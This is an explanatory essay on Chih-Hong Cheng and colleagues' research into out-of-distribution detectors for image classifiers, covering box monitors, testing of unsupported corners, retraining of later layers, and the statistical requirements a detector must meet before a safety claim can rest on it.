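# Chih-Hong Cheng and co-authors on the rigorous design of out-of-distribution detectors

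## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how does a box monitor work?

An out-of-distribution (OoD) detector, also known as a monitor, runs alongside a neural network and warns when an input is unlike the network's training data. For example, a network trained on photographs of traffic signs may receive an image of a billboard, or one taken through a snow-covered lens. The network still has to pick one of its known classes, and nobody can say in advance how good its answer will be. The detector either accepts the input as in-distribution or rejects it. After a rejection, the system can ignore the network's answer, request human help or switch to a safe state.

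Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that an out-of-distribution (OoD) detector is itself a safety component. Safety engineers often pair a "doer", which performs a function, with a "checker", which monitors the doer and intervenes when something goes wrong. They do this largely to save money. Safety standards grade functions by integrity level, and development gets more expensive with each level; Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026), in *SafeDSE*, cite an expert estimate that moving from level 2 to level 3 may double the cost. With a checker built to a high level, the doer can be built to a lower one, but any fault the checker cannot detect must still be dealt with in the doer. If the neural network is the doer and the OoD detector is the checker, Cheng and colleagues argue, the detector needs "even more engineering rigor". They also point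 out that many of the best detectors use machine learning themselves, which makes that rigour harder to achieve.

Chih-Hong Cheng wrote the position paper with Changshun Wu and Saddek Bensalem, who worked in Grenoble, and Harald Ruess of the Munich institute fortiss. A year earlier, Cheng, Wu and Bensalem had published a method for testing detectors, written with Emmanouil Seferis, who was then Cheng's colleague at the research institute Fraunhofer IKS in Munich. Cheng had moved to the Technical University of Munich by 2023. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists him at the University of Oldenburg in Germany and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

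### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The cheapest detector would simply ask how confident the network is. A classifier produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax turns raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises from 2 to 5, its share rises to 0.98. The largest share is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the network is right, because the exponential in softmax can turn a modest difference in score into a share close to 1. Softmax also has no option for "none of these", because the shares add up to 1 whatever the image shows.

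Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top prediction had an average probability of 91%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then showed them 10,000 images of clothing. Around 4,000 of these images received a probability between 0.95 and 1 of being some digit, an error the field calls overconfidence.

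Softmax confidence still carries some information. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a random digit scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time, even though the noise also scored high. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax, spreads the values out further. With a constant of 3 and a cut-off of 0.6, the tutorial's detector could reject a large part of the clothing while still performing well on digits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a single clothing collection is a poor sample of everything that is not a digit.

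### Storing which neurons were on

Another approach is to look inside the network. Engineers choose a layer to monitor, usually one close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the image rather than individual pixels. The list of neuron values that an input produces at this layer is its feature vector. If a new input's feature vector is unlike any produced by the training data, there is reason to doubt the network's answer, even if its confidence score is high.

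Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built their monitor on this idea in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They worked with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and recorded only whether each neuron was on (above zero) or off. A layer of 40 neurons gives a string of 40 bits. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the strings of all correctly classified images, grouped by class. For each new input, the monitor checks whether its string is stored under the class the network predicts, and raises a warning if it isn't.

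A plain list of strings could grow very long, so they stored the strings in a binary decision diagram. This is a kind of flowchart that checks whether neuron 1 is on, then neuron 2, and so on, until a path ends in "stored" or "not stored". Where two branches continue in the same way, the diagram keeps only one copy. Looking up a string takes at most one check per neuron, no matter how many strings the diagram holds.

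Exact matching was too strict, so the monitor also accepts strings within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. If the only stored string is 001, a monitor with a distance of 1 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. This change considerably affected the results for the MNIST network, which misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

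| Allowed Hamming distance | Images that trigger a warning | Share of warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all the network's errors that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

A looser monitor gives fewer but more accurate warnings, and misses most of the errors. The right setting depends on how harmful a missed error is, which the table doesn't show. The validation images came from the same collection as the training images, so the figures show how well the monitor finds mistakes on ordinary digits, but little about how it handles foreign inputs.

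The diagrams can handle only about 200 variables in practice. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class, for example a quarter of the 84 neurons in a traffic-sign network. On/off patterns also treat a neuron barely above zero the same as one at full strength, and a tiny change in the image can flip a bit and cause a false alarm. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2021), Cheng addressed the false alarms by computing worst-case neuron values under small changes to the input, and also allowed more than one bit per neuron.

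### From bits to boxes

Box monitors keep the actual neuron values. Two groups arrived at them independently around 2020: Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, and Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. The construction is very simple. For every neuron *i* in the monitored layer, take the smallest and largest value that any training input produces, and add a small buffer δ on either side:

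$$m_i = \min_{x \in D} f_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in D} f_i(x) + \delta$$

Here *D* is the training data and $f_i(x)$ is the value of neuron *i* on input *x*. The monitor accepts a new input if every neuron value lies between $m_i$ and $M_i$, and rejects it otherwise. The accepted region is a rectangle for two neurons, a box for three, and a several-hundred-dimensional box for several hundred.

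The box monitor stores two numbers per neuron and makes two comparisons per neuron at run time, so it needs very little computation. Henzinger and colleagues built boxes for four layers of an MNIST network in about 8 seconds and checked 10,000 test images in 2 seconds. The on/off monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for a single layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

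A single box often covers too much space. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a layer with two neurons and eleven training inputs. Five of the feature vectors lie at the upper left: (0.9, 2.1), (0.6, 2.3), (0.3, 2.6), (0.8, 2.8) and (0.1, 2.9). The other six lie at the lower right: (2.1, 0.1), (2.9, 0.2), (2.3, 0.3), (2.6, 0.6), (2.2, 0.7) and (2.7, 0.9).

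Over the whole set, both neurons range from 0.1 to 2.9, so a single box with a buffer of 0.1 is [0, 3] × [0, 3]. A monitor can instead use one box per group. In the upper-left group, the first neuron ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second from 2.1 to 2.9, so the same buffer gives [0, 1] × [2, 3]. The box for the lower-right group is [2, 3] × [0, 1]. A monitor with several boxes accepts an input if its feature vector lies in at least one of them.

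A new input with feature vector (0.5, 2.5) lies in the upper-left box, so both monitors accept it. The monitors disagree on an input at (2.5, 2.5). Each neuron often reaches 2.5 on the training inputs, but no training input drove both that high. The single box still accepts the input because it checks each neuron separately. The two-box monitor rejects it because the first value is too high for one box and the second is too high for the other. The single box has an area of 9 and the two small boxes have a combined area of 2, so seven-ninths of the single box is empty space between and around the groups.

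With real data, a clustering algorithm has to find the groups. Henzinger and colleagues ran k-means on each class separately. This standard method sorts points into a given number of clusters around their averages, and they kept adding clusters until the fit stopped improving by much. Their monitor checks an input only against the boxes for the class the network predicted, so it also rejects an input that the network labels a bag but whose values inside the network resemble those of a shoe.

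In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) proposed a way to measure how much empty space the clustering removes. They divided the single large box into a grid of equal cells and counted the cells that the small boxes touch. In their five-point example, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. They also fitted a second set of boxes to inputs that the network had misclassified. A feature vector that falls in boxes from both sets gets the verdict "uncertain".

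A box can be too small. If it is drawn tightly around a few points, it will reject many ordinary inputs that fall just outside it. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with German traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. They used coarser clusters and then enlarged the boxes by 10%.

### Verifying only the later layers

Cheng and colleagues originally wanted boxes to prove properties of a network developed by Audi, which takes a camera image and proposes the next waypoint and heading for a car. A proof that the network never gives a dangerous output would have to cover every possible image, and an image has millions of pixels. Most combinations of pixel values are not pictures of anything, so attempting such a proof also turns up counterexamples that no camera would ever record.

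The box can avoid both problems. If the monitor watches layer *l*, a solver can ignore the image and the first *l* layers, and check only whether any point in the box makes the remaining layers compute a dangerous output. If no point does, every input whose feature vector lies in the box gets a safe output. The proof doesn't cover inputs whose feature vectors lie outside the box, so it holds only if a monitor checks each feature vector at run time and raises a warning when one is outside.

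Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the A9 motorway to prove conditionally that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in such a bend, and they suspected that the network itself was the cause. The proof also depends on a small extra classifier, which they trained to recognise right-hand bends from the monitored layer because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels. The proof does not cover bends that this classifier misses.

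This kind of proof still holds when the box contains empty space, because the solver has covered every point in the box, including those that no image has reached. Empty space does make the proof harder to obtain, since one dangerous output from an unreachable point makes the proof fail. Cheng and colleagues found that minimum and maximum values were often too loose for this reason, and sometimes added limits on the difference between neighbouring neurons. Without a proof, empty space is a risk because the monitor accepts inputs that fall there, and nobody has examined what the network does with them.

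### Boxes and Mahalanobis distance

Machine-learning researchers usually draw the boundary by statistics. For a single neuron, one can take the mean and standard deviation of its values on the training data and reject anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this keeps about 99.7% of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the many-neuron version of the same idea, the Mahalanobis distance. For a feature vector *v* and a class *c* with mean feature vector $\mu_c$, its square is

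$$d_c(v) = (v - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ records how widely the neurons vary and which of them rise and fall together. The detector computes this quantity for every class and rejects the input if the smallest result is above a threshold. Because of Σ, it can detect an unusual combination of individually normal values, which a single box cannot. Lee and colleagues tested the detector with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With a threshold that kept 95% of normal images, it caught 90.9% of the images from a different collection, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

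However, the formula assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same Σ for all classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked this on modern image networks and found that the assumption often fails badly. One network with 87.1% classification accuracy accepted 58.2% of the OoD images in their test. Another, with 84.5% accuracy but features that came much closer to the assumption, accepted 31.3%. Scaling every feature vector to the same length corrected much of the problem across the 44 networks they tried. An engineer who wants to rely on the threshold still has to check the assumption for each new network. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend falling back on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It is far more cautious, allowing up to one-ninth of the values to lie beyond three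 standard deviations, compared with 0.3% under the Gaussian assumption.

A box assumes nothing about the distribution. It encloses every training vector used to build it, so the monitor will never reject one of those inputs, and an engineer can confirm this by inspection. However, one odd training image can permanently widen a neuron's range, whereas it would barely move a mean computed over thousands of images. Being inside the box also doesn't guarantee that a vector resembles the training data. The limits for different neurons usually come from different images, so even a tight box has corners that no training vector has reached, and the monitor accepts any input whose vector falls there.

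## How can a box monitor be tested where it has no training data?

Ordinary testing reveals little about the empty parts of a box. An engineer can run thousands of new images through the network and count the false alarms, but if the images come from the same source as the training data, most of their feature vectors will land near training vectors. Researchers have proposed coverage criteria for neural networks, modelled on those software engineers use to check that tests run every branch of a program. Cheng and colleagues object that a test can raise coverage without any direct relation to safety. They presented their own method in October 2022 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification. It looks for places where the monitor accepts inputs but has no training data nearby. To their knowledge, it was the first method for testing a monitor's decision boundary.

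### Counting the corners

In a corner, every neuron is at one end of its range. If neuron *j* ranges from $a_j$ to $b_j$ in a box, each corner restricts it to one of two narrow strips:

$$[a_j,\ a_j + \delta_j] \quad \text{or} \quad [b_j - \delta_j,\ b_j]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is a small margin. A corner is supported if at least one training image has its feature vector there, and unsupported otherwise.

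The upper-left box from the eleven-point example, [0, 1] × [2, 3], has four corners. With a margin of 0.15, the training vector (0.1, 2.9) supports the top-left corner and (0.9, 2.1) supports the bottom-right one. The other two corners are empty, although (0.8, 2.8) misses the top-right one by just 0.05 on each neuron. The monitor accepts inputs in the empty corners too.

Each neuron has two possible strips, so a box over *d* neurons has $2^d$ corners, and *k* boxes have $k \cdot 2^d$. A single box has 4 corners with two neurons, about 1.1 trillion with 40, and about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ with 84. Nobody can test them all, so Cheng and colleagues prioritize corners far from the training data, where the network extrapolates the most.

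### Writing feature vectors as strings

To compare so many corners with the training data, the method first turns every feature vector into a string of bits. It uses φ bits per neuron, where φ is at least 2. A value in the lower strip gets φ zeros, and a value in the upper strip gets φ ones. The method divides the range between the strips into φ − 1 equal intervals, and the code gains one more 1 with each interval. For the first neuron of the example box, three bits give these codes:

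| Neuron value | Code |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 (lower strip) | 000 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 001 |
| 0.5 to 0.85 | 011 |
| 0.85 to 1 (upper strip) | 111 |

The code for the whole feature vector joins the codes of its neurons, so (0.8, 2.8) becomes 011011.

Neighbouring intervals always differ in exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two codes is the number of steps between them, added up over all neurons. Many other codes lack this property, such as ordinary binary counting, where the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in two bits. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan warn in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) that Hamming distance can lose its physical meaning when several bits describe one neuron. The φ-bit code keeps the order of the intervals, but one step can be a small or large difference in value. Values of 0.84 and 0.86 are one step apart, and so are 0.2 and 0.8.

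Using more bits per neuron makes the distance measure finer, but it also enlarges the binary decision diagram that stores the strings. At three bits each, 84 neurons need 252 variables, which is above the practical limit of about 200. Cheng and colleagues do not report which φ they used in their experiments.

### Finding corners far from the data

The algorithm then works on whole sets of strings at once:

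1. Encode every training image and store the codes in a diagram. Call this set *T*.
2. Build the set *C* of all corners, meaning all strings in which each neuron's bits are either all 0 or all 1. The diagram can represent this rule without listing the strings, and the number of operations grows only in proportion to φ·*d*.
3. Subtract *T* from *C*, which leaves the unsupported corners.
4. Widen *T* by one bit. For each bit in turn, the algorithm applies existential quantification, which makes the diagram ignore that bit and accept either value. The union of the results contains every string within one bit of a training code. Repeat this Δ times to reach a distance of Δ.
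5. Subtract the widened set from the unsupported corners.

The result contains only corners that differ from every training code in more than Δ bits:

$$(C \setminus T) \setminus T_{\leq \Delta}$$

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a box for two neurons with three bits each. Its corners are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111, and the training data supports 000000 and 111111. The other training codes include 011000 and 011111. With a distance limit of 1, ignoring the first bit of 011000 adds 111000 to the widened set, so the algorithm drops that corner. The nearest training code to 000111 is two bits away, so the algorithm keeps that corner as a test case.

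In the [0, 1] × [2, 3] box, a limit of 2 would keep the bottom-left corner but drop the top-right one because of the near miss at (0.8, 2.8). Cheng and colleagues had also widened the stored strings in their 2018 monitor, but they did so to reduce false alarms.

A monitor with several boxes needs another check, because a corner of one box may lie inside another box. The method compares the outermost point of each proposed corner with every other box. If the point lies inside another box by more than the margin on every neuron, the method discards the corner, since Cheng and colleagues consider testing it a waste.

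This check can discard places that should be tested. A point deep inside the second box may be far from any training vector, but the method won't propose it again because it isn't in a corner of that box. The method misses empty space in the middle of a single box for the same reason. With a margin of 0.15, for example, the point (2.5, 2.5) is not in a corner of the [0, 3] × [0, 3] box.

### Retraining the later layers

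The monitor could be made to reject an unsupported corner. Cheng and colleagues suggest that extra boxes could cut such corners away, but they leave this for future work. In the 2022 paper they instead change the network so that it makes no strong prediction in those corners. A network that recognises ten digits should give each digit a probability of about 0.1 there.

Cheng and co-authors start with the feature vectors of the training images, each with its correct label. They then pick a set of unsupported corners, draw random points from each, and label every point with equal probabilities for all classes. Finally, they train the layers after the monitored layer on this mixture and freeze the others.

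The monitor stays valid because it checks the feature vectors that the frozen layers compute, and these stay the same for every image. If the engineers retrained the whole network, the feature vectors would change and they would have to rebuild the boxes. However, the repair invalidates any earlier proof about the later layers, such as the one for Audi's steering network, because it changes those layers.

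The repaired system's monitor still accepts inputs in the corners, so the system must also check at run time whether the network's highest probability is close to 1/10. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an additional way for the network to identify OoD inputs.

Cheng and co-authors tried the method on two networks, with the monitor on the penultimate layer of each. They monitored 40 neurons in the MNIST network and 84 in the network for German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection. For each network, they took 1,000 unsupported corners and drew 10 points from each corner.

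On MNIST, points from many of the corners got a high softmax value before the repair, even though the corners were more than three bits away from all training data. After the repair, Cheng and colleagues report an average softmax value of 1/10 for these points. Accuracy on the training images fell from 99.34% to 99.24%, or about 60 more errors in 60,000 images. Test accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.84%, too little to count as an improvement.

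Cheng and colleagues give the settings for the traffic signs but no confidence or accuracy results, and their appendix covers only a method for generating images. For MNIST, they report results for the repaired network only on the corners they used for retraining. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned its new training examples, but little about how it behaves in other corners.

### How much can 1,000 corners show?

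Cheng and colleagues do not calculate how many corners the training data can support, but their definitions imply a limit. Each training image can support at most one corner, so 60,000 images support at most 60,000 of the MNIST network's 1.1 trillion corners, or about one in 18 million. Almost all corners are therefore unsupported, and the difficulty is choosing which ones to test.

A distance limit of 3 hardly narrows that choice. Every neuron that is not at the corner's end of its range adds at least one differing bit, so a training image can rule out a corner only if it matches that corner on at least 37 of the 40 neurons. Even with two bits per neuron, the most favourable case, one image can rule out at most 80 corners. The whole training set then rules out at most 4.8 million, so more than 99.999% of the corners remain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work could rank corners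 by estimated probability instead of Hamming distance, which would probably make better use of a small number of tests.

One thousand corners are about a billionth of the total, but a random sample can be informative however large the population is. If an engineer drew 1,000 new corners at random after the repair and all of them passed, the engineer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all corners fail. That could still leave more than 3 billion failing corners, and how much they matter depends on how often real inputs reach them.

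Cheng and colleagues don't say how they picked their 1,000 corners, so we can't make even this kind of estimate. A program that reads consecutive strings from a decision diagram might return corners that differ in only ten neurons, which are enough to give 1,024 combinations.

The choice of corners matters even more because the monitor is on the penultimate layer. In a standard classifier, only the output layer comes after it, and that layer computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of the neuron values plus a constant. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the box's outermost corners, so each class's score at that point is the same weighted average of its scores at those corners. If all ten classes had equal scores at each of those corners, they would have equal scores everywhere in the box, including at every training image.

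So nobody can repair all the corners in such a network and keep it confident about ordinary digits. The reported success probably means either that the 1,000 corners were similar enough for the output layer to treat them as a special case, or that the network became less confident about digits as well. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. Cheng and colleagues would need to report the network's confidence on ordinary digits after the repair. Monitoring an earlier layer would remove this obstacle, since the layers after it could compute more than weighted sums.

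The same property makes testing faster, because a weighted sum over a box always reaches its largest value at a corner. An engineer can find where one class leads another by the most by choosing, for each neuron, the end of its range that increases the lead. Ten digits make 90 ordered pairs, so 90 short calculations give the largest lead of each class over every other class across all 1.1 trillion corners. The engineer can then look up these corners in the diagram to see which are unsupported. Pushing every neuron to an extreme also tends to drive the scores apart, which helps explain why the network was so confident in the corners before the repair.

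### Can a real image reach a corner?

In the confidence tests, Cheng and colleagues chose neuron values directly, so some of the combinations may be ones that no image can produce. For example, if two neurons respond to the same pen stroke, perhaps no image can push one to its maximum and the other to its minimum. High confidence in a corner that no image can reach is harmless, so there is no need to repair it.

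Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of producing images for the corners. In the first, they took the five images that gave a neuron its highest values and the five that gave it its lowest. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neuron's value back through the network and marks the parts of the image that contributed to it. If different parts of the image contributed to the high and low values, a person could combine the right parts into a picture for any corner. But the parts overlapped. On a 20 km/h sign, much of the area that contributed to a neuron's highest values also contributed to its lowest, and they concluded that people would struggle to compose images this way.

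The second attempt used optimisation, much as in adversarial attacks, where someone changes an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. Starting from a training image, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce this quantity:

$$-\lambda \cdot \text{crossentropy}(f^L(x), y) + \lVert f^l(x) - p_c \rVert_2$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct class, and $f^L(x)$ is the network's output. The cross-entropy is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, so the first term rewards a wrong answer. The second term is the distance between the feature vector $f^l(x)$ and a chosen point $p_c$ in the corner. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

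This sometimes worked. In one case, the altered image of a "1" landed in the chosen corner, where the network read it as a "4" and the monitor accepted it. Cheng and colleagues give examples but no success rate, and they found corners hard to hit when the margin was small. The formula has no term that keeps the image natural or close to the original, so a camera might never record anything like the result.

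A failed search doesn't prove that a corner is unreachable. Cheng and colleagues say that only formal verification could settle this, and they give that as another reason for the repair. Verification would have to cover the image and all the early layers, and box monitors were meant to avoid that work.

Even much narrower questions can take a long time to answer. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) examined whether a network's output stays the same when the camera moves or tilts slightly. It reported verification times of 8 seconds for MNIST and 5,324 seconds, or about an hour and a half, for a network trained on GTSRB. None of the traffic-sign cases was robust. These tests varied only the camera's position or angle, whereas a proof that no image reaches a corner would have to let every pixel vary.

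A simple count would take less work and would give at least a rough idea of the practical risk. An engineer could run ordinary test images and foreign images, such as pictures of clothing, through the network and record how many of each land in unsupported corners. If ordinary images rarely land there, the monitor could reject those corners with few false alarms. If most of the foreign images that the monitor accepts land elsewhere in the box, corner tests would miss the larger problem. The 2022 paper contains no such count.

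### Checking a detector around real images

In *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how detectors respond to changes such as rotation and different lighting. Their framework, Vood, aims to guarantee that a detector withstands a given range of such changes. Every input Vood considers is a transformed image, so the question of whether an image can reach a given corner does not arise.

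Vood relies on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the detector's score can change as the transformation changes. Suppose the score can change by at most 2 points per degree of rotation. If the score is 5 points on the accepting side of the threshold at one angle, the detector must accept the image at every angle within 2.5 degrees. A finite number of checks can then cover a range of angles.

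Zhang and colleagues prove that most OoD detection functions have this property under natural transformations. They estimate the limit with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, and add a safety factor. An optimisation method then uses the estimate to search the range of transformations. Vood treats the detector as a black box, so it works with many kinds of detector. The guarantee depends on the estimate, because if the score can change faster than estimated, a bad angle might lie between two checks.

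Zhang and colleagues do not cite the work on box monitors, and applying Vood to one would take some adaptation. A box monitor only accepts or rejects, so its output jumps at the edge of the box. An engineer could replace that output with a graded score, such as the smallest gap between any neuron value and its nearest limit. Vood might then show that a slightly rotated stop sign stays inside the box, or that a rotated billboard stays outside. It would not search for corners of the box that the monitor accepts without supporting training data, so an engineer would still need a method like that of Cheng and colleagues to find them.

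## What must a detector guarantee before a safety claim can rest on it?

Tests can reveal where a detector may accept inputs it should reject, such as in the unsupported corners of a box, but engineers also need to know how good the detector must be. For a simple monitor, they can work this out from the safety goal. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with the robot's braking distance. A camera image doesn't allow this comparison, because pixel values don't directly show where people are.

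### Four requirements

In their 2023 position paper, Cheng and colleagues start from the claim that a safety engineer usually has to support: the system's error rate is below some limit ε within its human-specified operational domain (HSOD). The HSOD is the set of conditions in which people have decided that the system should work. If a car is not supposed to drive in snow, images of snowy roads lie outside its HSOD. They also call the network "certain" about an input if engineers can rely on its prediction, judging by something other than its own confidence score. Their four requirements are:

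1. The detector accepts only inputs inside the HSOD.
2. If the network is uncertain and the system reports "uncertain", this counts as a correct output.
3. When the network is certain, its error rate is below ε.
4. The detector rejects every input about which the network is uncertain.

Requirements 1 and 4 apply to the detector. If *A* is the accepted region, *H* the HSOD and *C* the set of inputs about which the network is certain, they are both set containments:

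$$A \subseteq H \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \subseteq C$$

Requirements 2 and 3 give the overall error limit by splitting the inputs into two cases. Uncertain inputs cause no errors, because "uncertain" counts as correct, so only the certain ones contribute:

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{uncertain}) \cdot 0 + P(\text{certain}) \cdot P(\text{error} \mid \text{certain}) \leq \varepsilon$$

If the network is certain about 80% of inputs and errs on 0.05% of those, the overall error rate is 0.04%. This figure holds only if the system reports "uncertain" when it should. An input can resemble the training data and still leave the network uncertain. Requirement 4 forbids the detector from accepting such an input, which it would do if it checked only for resemblance.

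Engineers can check the two containments separately, because neither depends on how *H* and *C* overlap. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, even if the network reads it well. The network may not have learned a rare European sign from a handful of training images, even though that sign is inside the domain. One team could therefore test the detector against weather and location labels while another tests it against the network's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues add that the detector does not have to produce its own uncertainty estimate.

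The requirements don't limit the error rate among accepted inputs. Suppose the network is certain about a million inputs in the HSOD and gets 500 of them wrong, a rate of 0.05%. A detector could accept only 100,000 of these inputs, including all 500 errors, and still satisfy both containments. The error rate among accepted inputs would then be 0.5%. The rate over all inputs would stay at 0.05% only because it counts the 900,000 rejected inputs. A safety claim therefore has to state which of the two rates ε limits.

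### Why calibration is not enough

Developers often judge a confidence score by its expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

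Cheng and colleagues conclude that a good calibration score doesn't directly support a safety claim, and that pursuing one can easily lead to unnecessary engineering work. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet it errs on 40% of inputs. Another model might report 90% confidence every time but err on 0.1% of accepted inputs. Its calibration error is 9.9 percentage points, yet it would meet an error limit of 0.2%.

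Calibration can still help in building a detector. If a score were perfectly calibrated, a system that accepted only predictions with at least 99.9% confidence would be wrong on at most 0.1% of them. But a ten-bin calibration test can't confirm this, because its top bin mixes scores of 91% with scores of 99.9%. A score can also be well calibrated on ordinary images but far too high on out-of-distribution ones.

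### Three practical problems

Cheng and colleagues expect the containments to be difficult to prove formally, so they suggest statistical hypothesis tests on sampled data. The sample has to represent what the system will encounter. For cars, they propose using all the images that a fleet with the same configuration collects over a long period, such as a year. The sample must include natural images from outside the HSOD, because a detector can break requirement 1 only by accepting such an image. A manufacturer could collect these images by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners would use in all reasonable situations. It could later upgrade the cars to drive themselves within a narrower HSOD.

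But the upgrade might change how people use the cars. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the error rate by weighting each input by its probability in operation. If owners let the car drive itself mostly at night, the error rate can rise even though the network is the same, and a year of mostly daytime data would not show the rise.

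Engineers also need an objective way to decide whether the network is certain. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking that its prediction on a test image is correct, then adding small random changes to the image and checking whether the prediction stays the same. They connect this to randomized smoothing, which defends against adversarial attacks by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. Engineers don't have to map the whole region *C*, because they only need to decide whether the network is certain about each sampled image.

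However, a network can make the same mistake on every noisy copy of an image, such as classifying a billboard as a stop sign. The check for correctness detects this on labelled test images, but stability alone would not reveal it on a new image. Stability also depends on the size and kind of the changes. A prediction that stays the same under faint pixel noise may differ when the brightness changes, and Cheng and colleagues don't say how large the changes should be.

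The last problem is how to describe the HSOD. If the HSOD is limited to Munich, a standard detector is unlikely to distinguish images taken there from images of other German cities. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend describing it by attributes that affect the image, such as weather and pedestrians' features. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes a related distinction between the distribution of sensor data and a domain that people describe in words.

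A written description may also be too broad. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that engineers often lack a complete formal description and have to use an incomplete one, which covers more than the intended domain. If it excludes snow but doesn't mention hail, a detector can conform to it and still accept images of hail that the system was never meant to handle.

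Some conditions are easier to check without the image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway while an aircraft is landing. They assumed that the aircraft's instruments supply its position and angle, and compared these with the permitted ranges. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (about 64%) passed the same check. A detector fitted to all the images would have treated the rest as normal, in breach of requirement 1. Dario and colleagues removed those images before training.

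### What a test without errors shows

Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and engineers test the system on *n* independent inputs that the detector accepts. If the true error rate were 0.1% or higher, the probability of seeing no errors would be at most $0.999^n$. This falls just below 5% at *n* = 2,995:

$$0.999^{2995} \approx 0.04996$$

If a test of 2,995 accepted inputs finds no errors, it supports the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If it found one error, the engineers would need about 4,700 inputs to support the same claim. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million inputs without an error.

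The inputs must be independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a car records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, probably on one road and in one kind of weather.

The same calculation works for the containments, but it limits only the rate of violations. Suppose a detector accepts every snowy image, and snow appears in one accepted image in 10,000. A random sample of 2,995 accepted images would contain no snow about 74% of the time. The engineers would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of accepted images violate requirement 1, but the detector would give no protection in a snowstorm. Testing snow separately partly solves this problem. If the detector rejects all 2,995 images in an independent sample of snowy images, the engineers can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.1% of such images. This still doesn't prove containment, because a few snowy images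 might land in an unsupported corner of a box.

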